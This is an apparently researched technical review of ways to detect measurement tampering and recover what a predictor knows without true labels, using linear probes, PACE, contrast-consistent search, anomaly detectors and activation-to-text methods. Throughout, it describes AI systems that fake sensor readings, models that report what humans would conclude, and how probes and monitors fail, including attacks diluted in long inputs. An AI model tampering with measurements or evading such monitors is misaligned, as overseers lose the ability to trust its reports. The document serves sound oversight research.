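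Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.5 when the system is in a particular true state, and each of six trials contains two time steps in that state. A model that uses one state for both steps estimates the probability from 12 observations, with a standard error of √(0.25/12), or about 0.14. A model that uses a different state for each step has only six observations per state, so its standard error is about 0.20. With thousands of trials, both errors are close to zero, so ordinary co-smoothing doesn't distinguish the two models.

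The test needs no true labels, only a measurement held out of training, so a developer could try it with a spare sensor. But it can detect unnecessary states but not missing ones, so a model that doesn't track the diamond could pass if the same tricks fool the spare sensor and the others.

### How far ahead the model has to predict

Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, studied when a network learns how the places in an environment are arranged. Their simplest environment is a line of S positions. The network receives a position and a move of up to A steps in either direction, and must predict the position reached. Every position has an arbitrary code, so the input doesn't show that position 4 is next to position 5.

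A network can solve this task perfectly by memorising every combination of position and move. The embeddings in the last hidden layer showed no clear order when the moves were short, but they lay along a curve in the right order when moves could cover half the line. The range of moves needed to produce this order grew in proportion to the length of the line, and the network also had to be deep.

Ratzon and Barak explain this with the best linear predictor for the task. Longer moves connect each position to more of the others, so a few directions, which amount to adding the move to the position, account for more and more of what the network has to predict. Deep networks tend towards solutions that use few directions. For positions arranged in a ring, the effective number of dimensions in the predictor's position weights is

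$$\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}.$$

With 100 positions, this is about 32 when moves cover one step, 4.1 when they cover up to 10, and 1.6 when they cover up to 25.

The pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to take a handwritten digit and a number to add, and to draw the digit for the sum. Networks trained with a wider range of numbers did better on combinations left out of training.

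In all these tasks, though, the target reveals the state. Predicting further ahead changes how the network organises a quantity it has to predict anyway. For the vault, predicting further ahead would help only if a later measurement depended on the diamond, such as a report from a buyer who examines it a month later.

### What vehicle models keep

Spotorno and colleagues found that their untrained encoder retained position, speed and yaw slightly better than their trained ones. They also measured geometry and response. Their models compress half a second of signals from a simulated vehicle into an embedding, then predict the embedding half a second and one second later. At one second, all 90 models predicted the embedding better than a forecast that it would not change. Linear readouts of the vehicle's current state had a median R² of 0.91 to 0.93.

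To test geometry, the researchers took each case's 30 nearest neighbours in physical terms and checked how many were also among its 30 nearest in the embedding. The overlap was 27%, compared with about 1% by chance. Untrained encoders did slightly better here too.

The models were much worse at predicting the response to commands. The researchers changed the steering or pedals slightly and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's. For changes to future commands, the predicted effect was typically between a third and a half of the right size, and often in the wrong direction. For changes to past commands, it was five to nine times too large. When the models had to choose among a few similar commands, they did worse than always keeping the original one. On a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst, the models averaged about 0.55, while always keeping the original command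 averaged 0.19.

In the recordings, the driver reacted to the vehicle's motion, so commands and motion varied together. A model could therefore predict well from the motion and learn little about the separate effect of a command. Even a uniformly small prediction error would not rule this out. The function

$$f_n(x)=\frac{\sin(n^2x)}{n}$$

never exceeds 1/n in size, but its slope at zero is n. A vault model could likewise be accurate on recorded programs and still be wrong about which readings would change if someone removed the diamond.

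### Which features of the task went with recovery

| Quantity | Does accurate prediction depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force, from 2 past positions | Probably | Precise linear readout |
| Force, from 100 past positions | No, fitting an ellipse is enough | Less precise readout |
| Othello discs, "mine" or "yours" | Yes, for most of the game | Almost perfect linear readout |
| Complete Othello board, in the inductive bias probe | Only as far as it changes the legal moves | Weak bias towards it |
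| Hidden Markov state | Yes | Recovered, often with extra states |
| Order of positions, short moves | No, memorising is enough | Disordered |
| Order of positions, long moves | No, but memorising takes far more | Ordered |
| Vehicle's speed and position | Yes, and the input contains them | Recovered, but no better than without training |
| Vehicle's response to commands | Hardly, in the recorded driving | Poor |

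Recovery was most successful when the model could hardly predict well without the quantity, or when the alternatives were much more complicated. In Garg, for example, small transformers had to estimate an overall effect from several simulated studies, which requires knowing how much the studies truly differ from one another. The models never received that quantity, but probes recovered 84% of what could be inferred about it from the inputs. On a different kind of data, the raw R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34 because the inputs were less informative, but the probes still recovered 85% of what was available.

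High accuracy did not distinguish the successes from the failures. The orbit model with an R² above 0.9999 failed the force test, and among Liu and colleagues' models the better predictors had the worse readout of force. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, found something similar across seven simulated systems. More accurate networks generally arranged their embeddings more like the observed trajectories, but transformers often forecast well without doing so. (The measure compares arrangements, and does not test whether a network recovered the state.)

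Fitting the training data more closely doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new cases either. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), five of six pretrained video models reproduced all the levels of physical behaviour tested when given two seconds of history. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

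## Search for the truth when true labels are missing

Nanda and colleagues could find the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello because they could label every disc. A developer who wants to catch fake positives has true labels only for the trusted set. Some methods look for the truth direction by using the untrusted measurements in place of the missing labels, and others rely on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

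### Two rules that fit every trusted label

On the trusted set, a probe that outputs y and a probe that outputs "all positive" have the same loss, however many cases there are.

Christiano and colleagues faced the same ambiguity between their direct translator and human simulator, and described how each might work. They imagined a predictor that uses a network of linked variables, such as what occupies each point in space. People use a simpler network, in which one variable is the diamond's location. The direct translator computes this location from the predictor's variables by checking each point until it finds the diamond. The human simulator ignores most of those variables and predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

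One proposed remedy is to use some sensors that the model never has to predict but that the people labelling the cases can see. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that a human simulator could also predict these hidden readings, then work out what a person would conclude from the full set. This may take little more computation than the original simulator needed.

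In the vault, the counterpart of the human simulator is a probe that reports a diamond whenever all three measurements look good. It has an advantage over the truth probe because the measurement direction certainly exists and probably has a wide gap between the two groups, while the truth direction may be weak or missing.

Suppose the embedding has two entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the cases cluster around three points:

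| Group | Centre of the cluster |
|---|---|
| Real positives | (10, 1) |
| Fake positives | (10, −1) |
| Negatives | (−10, −1) |

The first entry follows the measurements and the second follows the truth. No linear probe can separate Real from Fake better than one that uses only the second entry. That probe's AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The trusted set contains only real positives and negatives. The best probe for separating them has weights proportional to (10, 1), the direction from one centre to the other. Along that direction, the real and fake positives are only 2/√101, or 0.20, apart, so the probe's Real vs Fake AUROC is about 0.56. The probe would still classify the trusted cases almost perfectly, and the developer couldn't detect this failure from the trusted data.

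### Four probes from the 2023 benchmark

Roger and colleagues tested four ways to train a probe on the frozen embeddings of a pure prediction model without using true labels from the untrusted set. All four fit into one formula:

$$\min_{w,b}\;E_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(s(w\cdot h(x)+b),\,\ell(x)\big)\Big].$$

They differ in the cases D and the labels ℓ. Below, T⁺ and U⁺ are the trusted and untrusted cases whose measurements are all positive, and U^i contains the untrusted cases whose measurements disagree.

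| Method | Cases D | Label ℓ(x) is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on trusted data | T | all measurements are positive |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | T and U^i | the measurements agree |
| Dirtiness probing | T⁺ and U⁺ | the case is trusted |
| Probing after concept erasure (PACE) | T, after removing one direction from h | all measurements are positive |

The *probe on trusted data* assumes that the truth is linearly readable and that fitting favours it over the measurements. The second assumption fails in the example above.

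*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses failed tampering attempts, in which the measurements disagree. Each version of the vault's training data has about 3,000 such programs. The probe learns to separate them from trusted programs, and the researchers hope it will also give low scores to programs where the tampering succeeded completely. This works only if partial and complete tampering look alike in the embedding. That is plausible in the vault, where rewriting one report takes much the same code as rewriting all three. It would be less plausible for tampering that works on either every sensor or none.

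*Dirtiness probing* relies on the assumption that fake positives are stranger than real ones. It trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake cases. If the fakes differ more from the trusted cases than the real ones do, the probe should assign them a higher probability of being untrusted. Roger and colleagues leave out negatives because they are strange for a different reason. They also think it may matter that the probe reads the position of the aggregated prediction, where any strangeness is more likely to concern the measurements.

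These two methods look for signs of tampering or for unfamiliar cases, not for the diamond, so they can succeed even if the embedding doesn't represent y at all. They would also reject a safe diamond if the protector had tampered with the reports unnecessarily.

PACE does look for the truth. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a direction that separates them shouldn't depend on the measurements. PACE therefore removes the measurement information first and fits the trusted probe to what remains. It finds the difference between the average embeddings of untrusted positives and untrusted negatives,

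$$d=E_{U^+}[h(x)]-E_{U^-}[h(x)],$$

where U⁻ contains every untrusted case with at least one negative measurement. It then projects each embedding onto the space at right angles to d:

$$\pi(h)=h-\frac{(h\cdot d)\,d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

After this step the two groups have the same average, so no linear probe trained to tell them apart can have a lower loss than a constant guess. Roger and colleagues also tried removing the direction of a trained measurement classifier, but this didn't work. The reason may be that a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from d, as in the earlier example of the readable and the used direction. Removing the classifier's direction then leaves the two averages different, and a new probe can pick up the difference.

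### When erasing the measurements uncovers the truth

Suppose 20% of the untrusted positives in the two-dimensional example are fake, as in the vault's training data. The average positive is then at (10, 0.6), and d is (20, 1.6). Removing d leaves one dimension, along (−1.6, 20), where the real positives are centred at 0.20, the negatives at −0.20 and the fakes at −1.79. A probe fitted to the trusted cases associates higher values with "diamond", because the real positives are slightly above the negatives. That rule also ranks real positives above fakes, with an AUROC of about 0.92, up from 0.56.

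The fakes make this possible because they pull the average positive away from the real positives. As a result, d no longer points exactly from the negatives to the real positives, and removing d leaves a small difference between those two groups. Without fakes, d would be (20, 2), and both groups would be centred at 0 after the projection. The probe would have nothing to learn from the trusted set, and the sign of its weight would depend on sampling noise, so its AUROC would be 0.92 or 0.08 with equal probability.

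The remaining gap between trusted positives and negatives is about 2f, where f is the share of untrusted positives that are fake. With only two entries, even a small gap is enough if there are many trusted cases. But a real embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a probe will find chance differences in many of them. Suppose we add 1,000 entries of pure noise and fit the probe to 2,500 trusted positives and 2,500 trusted negatives, the numbers in the vault. Suppose also that the weights are the differences between the group averages and that we know d exactly. The weights on the noise entries then have a combined length of about 0.89, compared with a weight of about 2f on the truth.

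| Fakes among untrusted positives | Gap left in the trusted set | AUROC with 1,000 noise entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 on average |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.85 |

This fits what Roger and colleagues found when they varied the ratio of fakes to real positives in the vault. Dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tampering stayed accurate throughout, but PACE beat both when fakes were relatively common. As a developer succeeds in training an AI system not to tamper, fakes become rarer and PACE gets worse at catching those that remain. The developer also doesn't know the share of fakes, so Roger and colleagues suggest combining PACE with probing for evidence of tampering.

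### How the probes did on each dataset

The ground-truth probe sets the ceiling for all four methods.

| Dataset | Fakes among positives in training | Best methods without labels | Compared with the ground-truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 20% | Evidence of tampering (0.93), dirtiness (0.91) | At most 0.07 below |
| Generated stories | 45% | Evidence of tampering, then dirtiness and PACE | Far below |
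| Text properties | 9% | Evidence of tampering | Well below |
| Function correctness | 11% | None better than the simple baselines | Far below |

The paper's text and summary table differ on how close the methods came to the ceiling on the vault. The scores support the table, which puts them closer. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a method that scores 0.93 is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. That gap could still matter in practice, because a ceiling of 0.99 would mean a seventh as many wrongly ordered pairs as a score of 0.93. The paper's discussion section also says that some methods almost match the ceiling on both the vault and the stories, but its results for the stories contradict this.

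The vault methods scored about the same on programs built only from the held-out action templates, although removing templates at random makes this a fairly easy test.

To use a probe as an alarm, a developer also has to set a threshold without true labels. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of all the vault's positives as a mixture of two normal distributions, took the lower one to be the fakes, and chose the threshold that should let 5% of them through. The true rates were close to that, at 3.8% for probing for evidence of tampering and 3.5% for dirtiness probing. But an alarm this strict would also reject many real positives, about a third of them if the probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the real and fake scores each followed a normal distribution of the same width.

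On the stories, some probes trained on trusted data scored well below 0.5, although the ground-truth probe was almost perfect. The information was therefore available, but training on the trusted labels steered these probes the wrong way. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature separating real from fake positives, which they don't identify, runs opposite to what a probe naturally learns from the trusted set. It may be the apparent quality of the plan. The prompts for trusted stories asked for very simple English, and some asked for a silly strategy or serious flaws, so a probe could learn that a competent-sounding plan earns the money. It could then score fake positives above real ones, because an elaborate scheme to fool the auditor may sound more competent than an honest business plan.

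Probing for evidence of tampering failed on one version of the stories, in which the researchers had added a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be signs of interference. The probe could lower its loss by reading whether the auditor would notice tampering, but in a fake positive the auditor notices nothing. Training a new model on the same labels worked much better, with some variants scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers' explanation is that learning to predict the measurements had made the probed model attend to what the auditor would notice.

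On the text properties dataset, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues don't list PACE among the successes there, as we'd expect from the example above, since only 9% of positives are fake. But the predictor was also weak on this dataset, so the low share of fakes may not be the reason.

Function correctness was the clearest failure. A probe trained on functions that passed only some tests would have been useful if it had learned to recognise ordinary bugs, because a fake positive is a function with a bug. But the trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer, so a probe that has to separate trusted functions from untrusted ones can rely largely on length, which is little help in judging whether a long function is correct. Dirtiness probing has the same problem. The predictor's inaccuracy would also have lowered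 every score.

Variations on the best method helped little. Adding untrusted programs with consistently negative measurements made no difference on the vault and made results worse on the stories. Adding untrusted positives labelled as free of tampering didn't work, presumably because some of them were fakes. Fine-tuning the whole network, which could pick up a nonlinear encoding, made results worse on the vault and the text properties. A commenter under *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* has released a trained vault predictor that other researchers can use to try their own variations.

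### Contrast-consistent search

Another family of methods uses neither labels nor measurements. The best known is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It first turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For the vault, the question could be whether the diamond is still there at the end of the program.

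CCS first subtracts the average embedding of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a linear probe, followed by a function that turns the score into a probability p, to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions of a question. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than the truth would satisfy both conditions.

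Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can give the lowest possible loss, zero. Let g be any such property, with value 0 or 1, and set p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The first term of the loss is then (g − g)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. In the vault example, g could be y, but it could equally be "all three measurements are positive" or "the program has an even number of lines".

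Their second theorem starts from a probe that isn't perfectly confident. Replacing both probabilities for any question with 1 minus themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, doesn't change the consistency error. It doesn't change the confidence term either, if that term is modified to treat high and low probabilities alike, which the original version doesn't do. Flipping the probabilities for the right questions can therefore turn any probe into a classifier for any property without changing the loss.

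These theorems show that the loss doesn't favor the truth over other properties. They don't show that a linear probe can compute every property, or that training would find it. The property CCS finds depends on how the embedding is arranged and how the fitting goes.

In experiments with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, CCS tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word every time. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also found the word.

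A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt called Alice an expert and gave her verdict on the review, the methods predicted her verdict. In a subtler version, the task was to classify texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies.

The search failed even though the activations contained a truth direction. In plots of the activations, the largest split followed Alice's opinion, but within each half the reviews also separated by sentiment, which was the right answer.

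This is discouraging for a pure prediction model, because its training makes the measurements prominent. CCS could also easily find what the sensors report, since "the sensors show a diamond" and "the sensors do not show a diamond" are as consistent with each other as "there is a diamond" and "there is no diamond".

CCS may not depend much on its consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues found that it made similar predictions to PCA, which finds the direction along which the differences between the paired texts vary most. They cite an analysis of the original experiments in which PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. If so, CCS's performance comes mostly from pairing the texts, and the result again depends on which feature varies most.

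Both methods also leave the sign of the direction undetermined, so high values could mean either "true" or "false". Researchers usually use true labels to pick the sign that scores better. This takes only one bit of information, but with it a published score can hardly fall below 0.5. A developer who had to guess the sign could end up with a good detector whose answers are reversed.

### Checking whether a probe respects negation

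Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ask a stricter question of CCS. They give the probe a safe statement and a harmful one on the same subject, each followed by "Yes" and by "No", and check whether the four probabilities fit together. One of their measures is a contradiction index,

$$p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+)+p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-),$$

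where a bar marks the harmful statement. If the probe gives 0.85 to "Yes" after the safe statement and 0.88 after the harmful one, with 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is about 0.77. With 0.92 and 0.14 for "Yes" and the complements for "No", it falls to about 0.20.

In some of the pairs, the safe statement is the harmful one with "not" added, so a probe could separate them just by detecting that word. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Among the 16 models tested, scores fell for those whose probes had separated the statements well, which suggests that these probes responded to more than the presence of an extra word.

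The check can expose contradictions in a probe's answers, but it can't show whether the probe reads the truth about the vault or only the measurements. A probe that reads the measurements would also pass, because negating a claim about the sensors reverses its truth value too. The statements differ in offensiveness as well as truth, so a good score doesn't show which of the two the probe reads.

### Recent tests with harder data

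Later methods use more of the model's abilities but still work only if the right concept stands out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper tests the method's limits with an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was told only to judge which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than guessing. Searching for consistent labels could not uncover this preference, because nothing about good poetry suggests a rule about the sun.

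In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on true and false comparisons of numbers. That probe is similar in approach to the vault's trusted probe.

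One set of tests randomly added a distracting feature to solutions of school maths problems, regardless of whether the solutions were correct. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. These differences suggest that the damage depends on how prominent the feature is to the model, although the researchers didn't measure prominence separately.

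The results were worse for political claims, which had one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the question was about correctness, every method except those that combined many PCA probes agreed better with the political labels. The easy-to-hard probe failed here too. It had learned from true labels on easy cases, but those cases didn't contain the political feature, so the labels didn't teach it to ignore that feature.

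Another set of tests varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. If every solution is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting the average of each group should then remove the truth along with the word, much as PACE removes it when there are no fakes. CCS and PCA did get much worse in this case. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect, even though subtracting the averages should remove the truth there too. The averages evidently don't capture everything the probes use.

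Rare failures matter more for oversight, so the researchers also trained methods on sequences of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, though it had an advantage because its training data didn't change with the proportion of safe sequences. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS scored with balanced data.

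In the last set of tests, the data mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method would give the value judgements middling scores. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8. But for every method without labels from the task, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores when both kinds of statement had equal weight. These methods gave the value judgements scores that were nearly as confident as those for the maths. In the vault example, the similar case is a program whose effect on the diamond is too hard for the model to work out. A confident score for such a program would not be evidence that the diamond is safe.

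### Keep several candidates

A single search may find the wrong feature, so a developer can look for several and then choose among them. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 random probes or principal components. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the majority, and another by how well it did on the easy labelled data. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. The combinations sometimes helped, as with the political claims, but none was reliable across the tests. A majority vote is hard to trust when the distracting feature is the most prominent, because most of the probes may then detect that feature.

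In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers that all fit the labelled cases but disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. They reported that, on the 2023 benchmark, this method was competitive with earlier ones without using the untrusted measurements.

Disagreement suits the vault's ambiguity well, but the developer must still choose between candidates. The untrusted measurements can rule out a classifier that merely reproduces them. But a classifier that detects long or unfamiliar programs would also disagree with the measurements, and the trusted labels can't rule it out if it matches them on the easy cases. People could inspect the cases where the candidates disagree, as long as some are simple enough for them to understand.

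## Decide whether to rely on a linear representation of the truth

Most of the searches above fit a linear probe to a frozen model. A developer who doubts that the truth can be recovered from a weighted sum of activations could instead retrain the whole network, look for unusual activations or translate activations into words. Each alternative requires its own assumptions.

### What the assumption buys

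A linear probe has one weight for each entry in the embedding, plus an offset. The vault predictor's embeddings have 1,024 entries, so its probe has 1,025 numbers to fit, compared with 350 million in the network. With 5,000 trusted programs, a probe this small has almost no chance of fitting random labels perfectly, so a near-perfect fit means the probe has found a real pattern, though not necessarily the truth.

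This protection disappears when labels are scarce. A linear probe on embeddings with d entries can fit any labels on up to d + 1 cases, unless the embeddings line up in a special way. The embeddings for the generated stories have 2,048 entries, but the training data contain only about 420 trusted stories, so a probe could fit them perfectly whatever their labels were. Details such as the penalty on large weights and when training stopped would determine which of the many perfect probes training produced.

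Freezing the model also limits the probe to features the predictor learned from 25,000 programs, most of which had no true labels.

Probes are also cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each request, because Gemini already computes the activations when it answers. A separate measurement predictor would save less, since it has to run on every case. Roger and colleagues suggest having the AI system that chooses the actions also predict the measurements, which would let the two tasks share most of the computation.

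### What it risks

The embedding may encode the truth nonlinearly, or the probe may learn the measurement direction instead of the truth. The trusted cases may not reveal either problem.

A probe can also fail on new cases without warning. The simplest Gemini probe gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a linear score and averages the scores. It missed 14% of short attack prompts, but 99% of attacks placed in very large amounts of ordinary code.

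Averaging explains this. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, other tokens score −1, and a positive average triggers the alarm. A prompt with 20 harmful tokens out of 100 averages 0.2, so the alarm goes off. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, which is the average for a harmless prompt.

The overall average caused more of the missed attacks than linearity did. When Kramár and colleagues replaced it with the highest value of a running average, a linear probe missed only 2% of the long attacks, although it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. A nonlinear attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks. A more flexible probe can therefore also fail without warning, and the researchers found these failures only because they had labelled examples of long attacks.

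Training a model to score well on a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe reads instead of its own behavior.

### Retrain the whole network

Full fine-tuning can use features that no linear probe could read. The simplest version is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the trusted set alone. Roger and colleagues expect this to work when the untrusted cases are not too different and the truth is easier to compute than the aggregated measurement. The vault seems to meet the second condition, since the aggregate depends on both the diamond and tampering, but this baseline did worse there than the best label-free methods.

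Training first on all the measurements and then on the trusted set worked slightly better. Roger and colleagues hadn't expected this, because a good measurement predictor already gets the trusted cases right and so has little to learn from them.

Extra flexibility can also hurt. Full fine-tuning for evidence of tampering did worse than the linear probe on the vault and text properties, possibly because the labels in this method depend only on whether the measurements agree. A flexible network could predict the three measurements and compare them without learning what tampering looks like. It would then score fake positives as untampered, because their measurements agree.

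A linear probe can't take this shortcut using the measurement directions alone. Suppose that f(m) = w·m + b were positive whenever the measurements disagreed and negative whenever they agreed. For any linear f,

$$f(1,0,0)+f(0,1,1)=f(0,0,0)+f(1,1,1).$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. Unless the network has already computed the disagreement, the probe has to use something else, such as traces of the tampering itself. The probe's limited flexibility may therefore be an advantage here, but on the version of the stories that mentioned signs of interference, training a new model worked much better than probing.

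### Exclusion fine-tuning

*Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole network but withholds some cases from one of its outputs. It doesn't require a linear representation of the truth. Instead, it assumes that the network computes y once and uses it, along with clues about tampering, to predict every measurement. It works like this:

1. Train the network to predict the individual measurements on all cases, so that it still needs both y and the tampering clues.
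2. Train the aggregated prediction on every case except the untrusted positives.
3. Use the aggregated prediction to score the untrusted positives, and treat low scores as signs of a fake.

The paper's main text says that the method leaves out untrusted negatives, but the formula and the appendix leave out positives, which is the version that fits the reasoning. In the appendix's version, the loss is

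$$E_{T\cup U^-}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(M_0(x),\text{all }m_i=1\big)+\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(M_i(x),m_i\big)\Big]+E_{U^+}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(M_i(x),m_i\big)\Big].$$

The next table shows why omitting the positives might help.

| Case | Are all measurements positive? | y | Does it train the aggregated prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Trusted, diamond gone | No | 0 | Yes |
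| Untrusted, at least one negative measurement | No | 0 | Yes |
| Untrusted real positive | Yes | 1 | No |
| Untrusted fake positive | Yes | 0 | No |

In every case used to train the aggregated prediction, the correct answer equals y. Training doesn't require the network to connect the tampering clues to that output, so any existing connection may fade. If the output then depends on y alone, it will be high for real positives and low for fake ones.

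But a network that combines its separate predictions of the measurements would fit the same training cases and still fail on the fakes.

Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault, but Roger and colleagues found evidence against their explanation that it works by keeping y and the tampering clues separate. If it did, dropping the individual predictions should have lowered the score. They trained only the aggregated prediction, again without the untrusted positives, and the score was 0.90.

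Partial tampering may be a simpler explanation. Untrusted programs with mixed measurements usually contain some tampering, and all of them have a negative aggregate, so the network could learn to treat tampering as a sign of a negative. The method would then work for much the same reason as probing for evidence of tampering. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly on the stories and worse than the simple baselines on function correctness.

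### Flag unusual activations

Anomaly detection doesn't look for the truth at all. It learns what activations look like in trusted cases and flags new cases that differ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted embeddings. The formula measures distance relative to ordinary variation. A shift of 5 counts as only 0.5 along a direction where trusted cases have a standard deviation of 10, but as 5 where their standard deviation is 1.

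The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried this on quirky models, which answer correctly when the context contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In the original experiments, a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. The group therefore made the task harder by using many names for each role and keeping the test names out of the trusted data.

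The detectors were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on flagging Bob's contexts among hard questions. A detector using Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87 on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. A detector that also used statistics from the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94. It rescales the data so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test cases vary most.

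A method with a high average score can still do poorly on some datasets. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on most of the ten datasets but did poorly on science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence implies another. If the overall average weights the ten datasets equally, the average on those three was only about 0.6. The science questions may have been an unfair test, because nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false.

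Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to Llama 3.1, where the detector that averaged 0.94 on Mistral averaged 0.79. They concluded that no detector worked on every model and task, and that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

Avoiding the linear assumption also helped less than one might hope. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors did best where a linear classifier could separate Alice's contexts from Bob's. Different detectors tended to fail on the same datasets, so combining them may add little protection.

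In the vault example, an anomaly detector would flag a safe diamond if the protector used an unfamiliar but honest method, and would miss a fake positive that produced ordinary activations. Detectors that use test statistics suit filtering a large set of past cases, but a developer who must stop the first instance of a new trick has no such statistics for it.

### Ask for words instead of a score

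A developer could also ask a capable language model whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues think this would already solve some of their datasets, but they doubt it would work when a model can figure out more than people can. Human-written text contains many examples of what people would conclude but no correct answers to questions that only a superhuman could answer, so the model might report what people would think.

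*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

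The method needs no truth direction or labels, and its descriptions can mention possibilities that nobody had thought to probe for. But the training doesn't directly reward true or complete descriptions. If y accounts for less than 0.1% of an embedding's variance, a description can leave out the diamond and still allow an almost perfect reconstruction, even though a linear probe could still read y.

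Roger and colleagues mention another idea that uses only predictions. If a plan involves faking a meter reading, a weak predictor that doesn't detect the trick will predict a bad reading, while a stronger one that detects it will predict a good reading. A sudden change in predictions as predictors get stronger could therefore be a sign of tampering. It could also happen because the stronger predictor can model a clever but honest plan.

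### Choose where to set the alarm

Roger and colleagues set the vault's alarm by fitting two normal curves to the scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the alarm let through slightly fewer. An alarm this strict would also reject roughly a third of the real positives.

Whether such a threshold is useful depends on what happens to the rejected cases. If 20% of positives are fake, the alarm discards about 45% of all positives, and the share of fakes among the rest falls from 20% to just under 2%. That may be a good trade when filtering training data, but it would cause large losses if each rejection stopped a power plant from doing useful work.

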